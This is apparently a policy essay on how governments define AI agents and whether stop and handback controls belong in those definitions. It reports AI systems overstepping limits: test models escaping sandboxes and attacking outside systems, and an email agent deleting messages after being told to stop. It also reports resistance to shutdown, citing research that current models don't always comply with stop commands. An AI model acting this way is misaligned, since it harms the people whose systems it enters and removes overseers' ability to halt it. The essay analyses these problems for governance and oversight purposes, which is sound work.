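### Removing the preference for continuing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a different proposal. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley first proved a theorem about systems whose preferences meet several conditions, most of them standard. Such a system will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

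Thornley's solution is a system with no preference between shorter and longer runs. *The Veto Variable* points out that such a system doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal.

Having no preference between two things is different from rating them equally. Suppose the overnight assistant rated a one-hour run with ten repairs and a two-hour run with ten repairs equally. Because it prefers eleven repairs to ten, it would prefer a two-hour run with eleven repairs to the one-hour run, and would have a reason to avoid an early stop. Under Thornley's proposal, it has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a two-hour run with eleven repairs to one with ten, but has no preference between either of those and any one-hour run.

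Thorstad objects that solutions of this kind make a system perform much worse. An assistant with no preference for a longer run, for example, might not renew a password whose expiry would end its work. Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as general as the theorem suggests, and gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but it can still prefer to drop it *if asked*. An assistant could likewise want to finish the repair unless someone tells it to stop. This is promising, but the preference has to cover more than the moment of the request, because a dog that expected the command might run out of earshot.

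In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further and propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system has a goal but no reason to resist shutdown, so it is a counterexample to the claim that pursuing a goal always leads to resistance. It might manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. Developers can also train models to defer to people. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's suggestion that such training would produce a stable tendency to accept correction.

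Current models don't always comply when someone tells them to stop, as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found.

Whether a system pursues goals therefore doesn't determine whether it will stop when told to. Its reason to comply depends on its goal, how certain it is about that goal, and what it knows that the person doesn't. Even a system with every reason to comply may fail to stop because its software's stop command is broken.

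### Can a full agent be interruptible?

Some people might conclude the opposite, that a system isn't fully an agent if someone can stop it. They would argue that an agent acts autonomously, and that a system that runs only as long as a person allows it isn't autonomous. On this view, OpenAI's sentence about returning control describes a limit on agency.

A problem with this argument is that hardly any humans would be agents if agency required that nobody could stop them. The police can arrest someone in the middle of a task, an employer can end an assignment, and an anaesthetist can interrupt nearly everything a patient is doing. These interruptions don't show that the people weren't agents beforehand.

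The argument also confuses being able to stop an assistant with actually stopping it. Suppose two assistants are identical except that only one can be stopped, and nobody sends a stop command all night. Both read the same files, run the same tests and make the same edits. It would be odd to call only the one that can't be stopped an agent. Feng and colleagues accept that a system can be highly autonomous and still be stoppable, since their highest level of autonomy includes an emergency off-switch.

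A weaker and more plausible claim is that a system becomes harder to stop in practice the longer it works unattended and the more that depends on it. Shavit and colleagues compare this with the banking system and the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very large costs. This is a reason to worry about some highly autonomous systems, but not a reason to make being unstoppable part of the definition of "agent".

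### Operator override in autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department faced a similar choice in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system can meet this definition whether or not an operator is able to intervene.

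The ability to override instead defines a subclass, the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon system, which is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Such a weapon is still autonomous because it can select its own targets if the operator does nothing, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator to select them.

The supervised coding assistant resembles a semi-autonomous weapon, in that nothing happens without a person's decision. The overnight assistant with a working stop resembles an operator-supervised weapon, although "supervised" overstates the role of a programmer who has gone home. Without a working stop, the overnight assistant still belongs to the wider class of autonomous systems.

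Most autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some in the operator-supervised subclass, such as those that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast attacks. Under a separate design requirement, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended has to end it or ask an operator for further input. The Defense Department thus used the definition, the subclass and the duty to stop or ask for different purposes.

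The directive's wording would need some changes for software. It classifies systems by what their design allows, so a weapon with a faulty override could arguably stay in the supervised subclass. Its time limit is worth copying, though, because a stop command comes too late if it takes effect only after the price conversion has changed all 10,000 prices. SAE's driving automation standard, J3016, similarly distinguishes levels by who has to act if the system can't continue.

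### Four places for the requirement

Stopping and handback could enter an account of AI agents in four ways. The clearest test is the overnight assistant without a working stop.

| Option | What it would mean | Overnight assistant, no working stop |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Only systems that people can stop, or that can hand back control, are agents | Not an agent if the condition is interruptibility; possibly an agent if it is handback |
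| Subclass | "Interruptible agent" is one kind of agent | An agent, but outside the subclass |
| Graded property | Each agent gets a score for how well people can stop it or take over | An agent with a very low score |
| Separate duty | Someone has to make sure that agents can stop and hand back control | An agent whose developer or operator has broken the duty |

The simplest option is to define an agent as a system that must, among other things, be able to stop and hand back control. That could work for a voluntary label, but in a law it would exclude the systems that lack this ability, which are the ones that most need attention.

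A subclass is useful when some rule should treat its members differently from the rest of the class, as with the exemption for weapons. The subclass needs a precise test, because "a person can stop it" is true of almost any system if cutting the power counts.

Grading stopping and handback by degree would give more information than a yes-or-no test. An evaluator could measure how long a stop takes, whether it reaches sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and how much of the work a person could continue afterwards. The evaluator should report these measurements separately, because a single total could hide the difference between an assistant that stops within a second but leaves no record and one that takes ten minutes but leaves a complete record.

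A separate duty is the only option that makes somebody responsible, and China takes this approach to user control. A duty can also allow exceptions. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency, where shutting it down could do more harm than good. If stopping were part of the definition, that system would not count as an agent, or would count as one only until the emergency began.

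A regulator could combine the last three. It could require agents that handle payments to stop within two seconds, set a looser limit for agents that only read data, and call those that meet their limit "interruptible agents". These rules would work only if the definition of "agent" also covered systems that don't stop in time.

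## How governments and regulators define agents

Governments that want people to be able to stop AI systems usually put this in a separate rule rather than in their definition of an agent. Many have no such definition. Osmond and Jego found none that is both binding and widely adopted in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Most official definitions come from guidance, policy documents and web pages.

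### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to "AI systems" and doesn't use "agent" as a legal category. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, think this was deliberate, because lawmakers who define a system by what it does don't have to amend the law whenever developers change the design. Under Article 3(1), an AI system has these features:

- It is machine-based.
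- It operates, by design, with "varying levels of autonomy".
- It may adapt after deployment, but doesn't have to.
- It has objectives, whether explicit or implicit.
- It infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Nannini and colleagues argue that AI agents have every one of these features. A coding assistant, for example, infers from a failing test which file to edit, and the edit changes a virtual environment. But the scripted support bot is also an AI system under the Act, because its model infers which category a message belongs to. The definition therefore covers both a bot that calls a model once and an assistant that rewrites a company's code overnight.

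This category includes more than the model. According to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "machine" covers hardware and software, including the applications that control how the hardware performs tasks. The agent loop and the tools are therefore part of the system. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act gives the model's provider duties for the model and the agent's provider separate duties for the system.

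The European Commission says in its FAQ that the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents. But it classes agents as AI systems because they have an interface, and says only that they "usually" have one. MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the Commission's early statements led people to ask whether agents always qualify as AI systems. An agent that runs on a schedule, with no chat window, probably still qualifies, because Article 3(1) requires inputs and outputs but not a screen.

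The Act also places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that the Commission designates as posing systemic risk. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or its tool use can be decisive in that designation.

The rule on stopping is in Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them while they run. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If an agent stopped halfway through converting a price list that the shop was already using, that would presumably not be a safe state. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require handback, so nobody has to receive an account of the unfinished work.

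Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while customer service and coding agents normally aren't. Article 14 therefore wouldn't require a stop button on any of the three coding assistants, so the one with the broken stop command wouldn't violate it.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.

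There is little guidance on agents in the meantime. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The technical standards for human oversight were still drafts, due to be finished at the end of the year. In its FAQ, the Commission gives the new dates but still describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". It also mentions a call for tenders to help evaluate the safety and security of agents.

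### China

China's official definition is more specific. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

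This definition doesn't mention goals, although all 18 definitions the OECD had compared three months earlier did. A heating controller that learns a household's habits, takes commands from a phone and runs the boiler could arguably meet it. The definition also requires memory, which Article 3(1) does not.

DigiChina's *How China talks about 'agentic AI'* (2025) explains that Chinese writers use two families of terms: *dàilǐ*, which means a representative or proxy, and *zhìnéngtǐ*, which means an intelligent entity and emphasises its independence. The Opinions use *zhìnéngtǐ*, as Sinocism's bilingual text shows. The Chinese wording therefore gives even less support to the argument that an agent must be under its principal's control because that is what "agent" means in law.

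A later provision, item 6, covers user control. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed what users have authorised. Because some decisions need authorisation, the supervised coding assistant presumably counts as an agent even though it can't execute a command by itself.

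Item 6 doesn't explain how users would have the final say over actions an agent takes by itself. If the programmer hasn't reviewed an action beforehand, they can only have the final say by stopping it in time or reversing it afterwards. They couldn't stop the overnight assistant in time if it had no working stop, and they couldn't reverse a sent email. Other provisions call for tools that can detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, but the text doesn't set a time limit or specify a stop command.

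Commentators disagree about the document's legal force. The Wire's *China's landmark framework for agentic AI and why it matters* calls it a "statutory framework", and Forkast calls it binding. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls it "guidelines". The text supports Xinhua's description. It has no effective date and no fines, and much of it is instructions for officials and companies to research, explore or improve something. Under Chinese law, an agency can't create penalties through an opinion of this kind and needs a formal rule, or a law or regulation from a higher body.

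The document may still have a large effect. Under item 11, regulators are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors, and to use filing requirements, testing and product recalls in accordance with existing law. A bank or hospital could therefore face requirements because of the Opinions, but a regulator would need other legal authority to punish it. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes the document as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy of spreading AI through the economy. A statute may come later, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

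Some of the confusion may come from a different set of rules, which took effect in July. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao groups agents with AI ethics and humanlike AI as three regulatory developments of that month. But the measures Xinhua reported on 15 July in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) concern companion bots, which offer "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude task-oriented applications such as customer service and work assistance, so they wouldn't cover the coding assistants. The same article reports that three large Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had suspended their "AI agent features". Given the subject, these were probably characters that users could chat with, which is yet another meaning of "agent".

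China also has a practice guide from a national standards committee on deploying and using agents securely. Morrison Foerster describes guides in this series as practical advice rather than binding regulation.

### Data protection authorities

European data protection bodies disagree about whether an agent needs a language model and whether agentic AI needs several agents. Darous compares their definitions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) defines an agent as any software or system that can perform tasks with "varying levels of sophistication and autonomy", which would include the payroll program. It uses "agentic AI" more narrowly, for language models or other foundation models connected to tools. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, defines an agent as an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives, which would exclude a robot vacuum without one.

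The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, calls AI agents "single systems that can autonomously perform certain tasks" and reserves "agentic AI" for the coordination of several agents. CIANum, a French advisory council, rejects this distinction. It defines an agent as a program that uses AI models to make decisions or carry out actions, and prefers "agentic AI" for the whole field. It also proposes five levels of autonomy, starting with programs that only follow predefined rules. Darous, an engineer at the French data protection authority (CNIL), concludes that the ability to act and change its environment appears to be what makes a system agentic, though this isn't an official CNIL definition.

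None of these wordings includes a way to stop the system. The closest provision in EU data protection law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means and often gives the people affected a right to human intervention. A job applicant rejected by an agent may be able to have a human review the decision, but Article 22 doesn't give the company running the agent a way to halt it.

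### Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, as HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) notes. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) refers to version 1.5, so the authority has already updated it. The January version describes agents as planning and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. The framework, which is voluntary, separately recommends that organisations choose checkpoints at which a person must approve an action.

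New Zealand's guidance for businesses comes closer to the definitions that software developers use. Osmond and Jego quote it as describing a system that works for a person or for other software "by designing its workflow and using available tools". The definition includes tools and control over the order of steps, and it is one of the few official definitions in which an agent acts on someone's behalf. The fixed support script wouldn't qualify, since it doesn't design its workflow.

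The New South Wales government defines an agent as software that identifies tasks, makes decisions, acts and "adapts continuously through learning". It adds that agents work "with little or no human input". Taken literally, the learning requirement would exclude an assistant with no memory of earlier jobs, however much it could do within a single job.

### The United States

The United States has no federal definition of AI agents comparable to China's. Forkast reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found no known US government guidance specifically on agentic AI. This seems to conflict with a cybersecurity advisory on adopting agentic AI that Legal Theory Blog attributes to Australia and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. The research service may have been looking for a narrower kind of guidance.

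The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Unlike the EU's definition, this one doesn't require the system to infer anything. A thermostat that controls when a room is heated could therefore qualify, although NIST surely didn't intend that. The framework also recommends that organisations have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so.

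American law also has a much older definition of a software agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". A 2000 federal law has almost the same definition. The drafters wanted contracts to be valid even if a machine had handled one or both sides.

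The central condition here is acting without approval, one of the four kinds of autonomy. The payroll program could qualify because nobody reviews the payments it starts, but the supervised coding assistant probably couldn't, because a person reviews every command. The model law, too, puts human control in a different section, which sometimes lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a business's electronic agent cancel the result if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error.

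### The wordings compared

| Instrument | Status | Defining properties | Where human control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No definition of an agent. An AI system has objectives, some autonomy, inference and outputs that can affect an environment | Separate duty, for high-risk systems only |
| European Commission, FAQ | Preliminary guidance | Takes in input and executes actions that may affect its environment | In the Act |
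| China's Implementation Opinions | Policy document with no penalties of its own | Autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution | Separate provision: the user has the final say |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Voluntary | Plans and acts over several steps towards a user's goal | Separate recommendation: approval checkpoints |
| EDPS | Guidance | An agent performs tasks autonomously; agentic AI coordinates several agents | In data protection law |
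| ICO | Guidance | An agent carries out tasks with varying autonomy; agentic AI connects a model to tools | In data protection law |
| AEPD | Guidance | Uses language models to achieve objectives | In data protection law |
| New Zealand | Guidance | Acts on someone's behalf, designs its workflow, uses tools | Outside the definition |
| New South Wales | Guidance for government | Pursues a goal, decides, acts and learns | Little human input is part of the description |
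| NIST | Voluntary | No definition of an agent. An AI system produces outputs for given objectives | Separate recommendation to be able to deactivate it |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Binding where states have adopted it | Acts without a person's review | Lack of review is in the definition; correcting errors is in a separate section |

If these definitions mention people at all, they usually describe them as absent or doing little. A system that fits this description can still have a working stop command.

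The law professor Larry Catá Backer has compared more than a dozen laws and policy documents relevant to agentic AI, including the EU's AI Act, Singapore's framework, Canadian guidance for government employees and several American presidential orders. Backer argues that they share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, but that governments use it to pursue different goals: the EU to protect fundamental rights, Singapore to protect the integrity of markets, and China to pursue "socialist modernization under party-state coordination".

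The texts support this on oversight. Article 14 is meant mainly to protect people whom a high-risk system might harm, such as job applicants, who may have no say over the system. China's item 6 protects the authority of the person using the agent. A recruiter using an agent could keep the final say over every decision and still treat applicants unfairly. The shared vocabulary is less surprising than it looks, because several of the instruments, including the EU's Act, cover AI in general and take their language from earlier AI policy.

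### Osmond and Jego's four criticisms

Osmond and Jego argue that regulators repeatedly make four errors when describing agents: they attribute human thought to software, define agentic AI by the number of agents, treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and mistake stored text for learning. Their paper dates from March 2026, so it doesn't cover China's Opinions.

Osmond and Jego object that regulators who use words such as "reason" and "decide" will try to govern an imaginary mind and overlook the permissions that determine what an agent can do. The New South Wales wording, in which agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn", invites that mistake. But the ICO writes only of "mimicking some types of reasoning and planning", which doesn't imply that the software thinks. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition describes agents as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing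 multi-step actions". China's Opinions are also evidence against their prediction, because the definition is full of mental words but the document still calls for permission management, behavioural guardrails and secure connections to other software.

Osmond and Jego go too far in their reply to the ICO's worry that an agent's purposes might be too wide. They argue that the agent's instructions and tools strictly limit its purposes, so any misuse of personal data is a failure of access control. But the kettle shop's agent needs customers' order histories to handle refunds. It could use the same records to guess which customers would accept a smaller refund, and access control wouldn't prevent that. Written instructions might not prevent it either. Osmond and Jego make this point elsewhere, when they reject a proposal for treaty-following agents on the grounds that prompting a model isn't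 a structural constraint.

Osmond and Jego's complaint about the number of agents is the best supported of the four. The EDPS reserves "agentic AI" for coordinated agents, and a 2025 report for the European Commission describes agentic AI as a multi-agent system. Yet a single assistant with write access to a database can do more harm than five models that only exchange messages. However, the EDPS recognises single systems as AI agents, and its definition is a technical description that doesn't set the scope of a law. The AI Act applies to both single-agent and multi-agent systems. Osmond and Jego also claim that regulators define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems and so create a safe harbour for those at level 3, but none of the definitions they quote uses numbered levels.

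The paper misreads the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. The phrase means that the law covers a system whether it needs consent for every command or for none. It doesn't rank systems or imply that a chatbot becomes an agent when people stop watching it. The paper also criticises Singapore for treating agents merely as systems with a "human out of the loop", but it relies on Singapore's general AI framework from 2020. Singapore had published its framework for agents two months before the paper appeared.

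That older framework defines "human out of the loop" partly by the lack of any option for human override. The overnight assistant with no working stop would fit this category, but a version that someone was watching and could stop would not. Both versions would still be AI systems, so Singapore had used the ability to intervene to define a subclass of them.

The AI Act separates a model's provider from a system's provider, and a company using a system can also be its provider, as Nannini and colleagues explain. A company that puts someone else's model in a loop and connects it to a database would normally be the system's provider, although disputes are likely when several companies contribute parts. Osmond and Jego's claim that the Act has no clear way to assign responsibility in this case is therefore too strong. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool can also foresee that it might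 refund too much, even though nobody can predict its exact steps in a given case, so their claim that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable to its developer is too strong as well.

Osmond and Jego are right that most deployed agents have fixed weights and that saving notes doesn't retrain the model. New South Wales's phrase "adapts continuously through learning" describes such a system poorly. But they confuse the model with the system when they conclude that the system "has not changed at all". If a coding assistant saves a note that a certain folder is safe to delete, it may delete that folder the next night, with exactly the same weights. Nannini and colleagues treat accumulated memory as a form of adaptiveness and ask when such changes become a "substantial modification" under the Act. Osmond and Jego also misread New Zealand's guidance, which says that agents interact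 with external environments beyond their training data. They take this to mean that the model keeps learning, but it more naturally means that the agent can use outside tools and information.

They attribute these errors to a lack of computer scientists and engineers among the drafters, but cite no evidence about who wrote the texts. The explanation is hard to apply to NIST, which is a technical agency.

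Their own definition has a more serious fault. It requires an agentic system to adapt to human feedback and operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, it would exclude Summer Yue's email agent because the agent kept deleting messages after she had told it to wait and then to stop.

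## What the choice of definition changes in oversight

The EU, Singapore and China use different wording, but their official definitions all seem to include the three coding assistants:

| Instrument | Supervised assistant | Overnight assistant | Overnight assistant, no working stop | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | In scope | In scope | In scope | Binding, but with few duties for coding tools |
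| Singapore's agentic framework | In scope | In scope | In scope | Voluntary advice to the organisation that deploys it |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Probably in scope | In scope | In scope | Policy goals with no penalties of their own |

Version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, is the clearest text. It describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action, so an assistant supervised this way is still an agent. The framework lists controls such as human approvals as something an agent "usually" has, so an assistant without a working stop is an agent too.

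Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, warned in November 2025 that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to MLex. Deleting a file doesn't fit neatly under any of the outputs the definition lists, but "such as" introduces the list, so other outputs can count.

The obligations on a company whose product is in scope vary much more. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, a coding agent mainly has to meet the AI Act's transparency rules, plus the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into digital products.

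A narrower definition would make more difference. The definition in the American model law on electronic transactions covers only programs that act without a person's review. Suppose a rule used this definition and required companies to log agents' actions. If a programmer approved every command until six in the evening and then let the assistant run alone, the log would start at six and omit a disastrous command the programmer had approved at five.

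### Systems still under test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents involving Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also by Anthropic, added a fourth in September. In all four Claude incidents, a model was doing a security exercise that required finding a secret on a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it entered real organisations' systems.

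Most definitions would count these systems as agents because they used tools, chose their own steps and pursued an assigned goal for 10 to 34 hours per run. One of them broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, so a definition that required an agent to be able to stop and hand back control might have excluded it.

Whether the law covers them is less clear. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory, a description that doesn't fit an accidental escape well. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

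The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, argues that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

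Uuk's reading is attractive because the people whose systems an agent breaks into don't care whether the agent was on sale. But if the Act began to apply only when the model escaped, the company would then have duties, such as assessing risks, that it could have met only beforehand. The Commission's reading avoids this problem but stretches "placing on the market" to cover a model that nobody outside the company can use.

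The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened no formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings to open in December or January. They also suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument depends on the duties of companies that provide the most advanced models, so it would apply whether or not the models were part of an agent.

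China's Opinions, in Sinocism's translation, require safety throughout the process from research and development to deployment and promotion. Singapore's framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, so a developer testing an unreleased model isn't its main audience.

### Avoiding a threshold

If a rule applies only to systems that act without a person's approval, a company could try to avoid it by adding an approval button. The person who presses it may have no time to read the request, or may have pressed it weeks ago. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, asks for approval before it runs a shell command, but users can make that approval permanent for a project or a command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in HubSpot's Breeze agents, which require approval by default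 but can run in the background without it if they start automatically. Neither company is necessarily trying to avoid a rule, since permanent approvals save users repeated clicking. But a company could still describe a product with these settings as requiring human approval.

IMDA suggests checking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving everything without looking. It may also mean that the agent is good. Suppose one command in a hundred is bad. A perfect reviewer would reject nothing at all in about two-thirds of 40-command jobs, because

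`0.99^40 ≈ 0.67`

If a careful reviewer would reject 1% of commands, an auditor would need to see about 300 commands with no rejections to have good evidence of rubber-stamping (`0.99^300 ≈ 0.05`). The auditor would find out much sooner by planting a few clearly dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers.

A company could also split the overnight assistant into a planner, which chooses each step but can't run anything, and an executor, which runs whatever the planner requests and returns the result. Neither component would meet a definition that requires an agent to both choose the steps and change files, even though together they would do the same thing as the original assistant.

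Assessing the whole system solves this. IMDA defines an agentic AI system as software made up of one or more agents, so splitting the assistant doesn't take it out of scope. (If a rule applied only to several coordinated agents, which is how some bodies use "agentic AI", companies would have the opposite incentive and could merge their components into one.)

The whole system is harder to see when its parts belong to different companies. Suppose a recruitment agent asks another firm's agent to check references, and the second agent contacts applicants' former employers. The first company's assessment of who its product affects may omit those employers. Nannini and colleagues find this gap in ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing an AI system's impact. The standard works well for a single agent but has no method for including people whom sub-agents affect indirectly.

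### Who is responsible

Duties naturally fall on the company that trained the model if "agent" means the model, and on the company that assembled the system if it means the whole system. The second definition is clearly better for the overnight assistant with no working stop, because the fault is in the software around the model and the model's developer may have no way to repair it.

EU law gives duties to both, and a customer can acquire them too. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another system for a high-risk purpose becomes that system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. For models, however, the Commission's non-binding guidelines say that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes that model's provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore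 give a model access to its bank account without becoming the model's provider, since that takes no training.

IMDA divides the work among model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system builders, deploying organisations and end users. It holds that deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority similarly holds that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose stays responsible for how the agent handles personal data.

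The deploying organisation may know little about the agent it is responsible for. Staufer and colleagues note that a platform such as HubSpot's can't foresee every use of its agents, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. An individual overseer may be in an even worse position. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that overseers could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. A nominal approval click would make this more likely, because it records that a named employee consented.

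Liability law is particularly hard to apply to actions that nobody ordered. The law firm Steptoe notes that this area of law usually assumes clearly defined roles and responsibilities. Someone who sues for negligence has to show who was careless and how that led to the harm, which is difficult if the agent chose the harmful step on its own. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume in some cases that the carelessness led to the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

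The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software whether or not it counts as an agent. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company therefore can't escape liability just by showing that nobody told its agent to do something. However, the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the overnight assistant ruined a shop's price list, the shop would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

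The summer incidents show that how an action is explained can change who is held responsible for it. An outside partner built the exercises, and Anthropic ran its models in them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which emphasized the misconfigured environment. By September, it had concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. That conclusion places more responsibility on Anthropic's training. The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

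### Counting agents and incidents

The AI Agent Index reports on 30 products, out of 95 candidates that its researchers found. One list they consulted has more than 600. The Index offers no definition of its own, but it has to decide what to include, and its criteria do much the same job. A product must:

- work with at least intermediate autonomy, so that it does most of a task by itself
- reliably make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a high-level goal
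- have write access to a computer and choose its own tools
- adapt to new tasks
- be publicly available, general-purpose and ready to use without software engineering

The system must also be prominent, for example because its developer is worth at least $1 billion. The search-only chatbot fails because it lacks write access. All three coding assistants fail if they can only code, even though the overnight one is an agent under nearly every definition so far. The Index includes Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks, but excludes GitHub Copilot. It would also have excluded the models in the summer test incidents while they were unreleased.

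These choices affect the findings as well as the total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and related subjects, or 56%. But 13 of the 30 products are business platforms, which typically let customers build workflows with some agentic steps. Someone who followed Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents might leave these platforms out. The share of entries without public information would then be 66 of 136, or 49%, for the remaining 17 products.

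The figures on stopping would change more. The Index found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, while four others ran autonomously with no documented stop. Three of those four are business platforms, so excluding business platforms would lower the figure from four in 30 to one in 17. If the Index had required a documented stop for inclusion, every agent in it would have had one.

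The researchers relied on public information and didn't test the products, so some of the 20 documented stops may not work, and some of the other products may have undocumented stops. The data end on 31 December 2025, so they are of little use for judging products released since.

Incidents are no easier to count. Anthropic reports four incidents but seven runs, because one incident consisted of four separate runs that attacked the same target. The count also depended on the search. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the fourth was later found. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives one in 47,000 for the first scan and one in 120 million for the last. The second rate is far lower mostly because the larger set included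 many transcripts that had nothing to do with security exercises.

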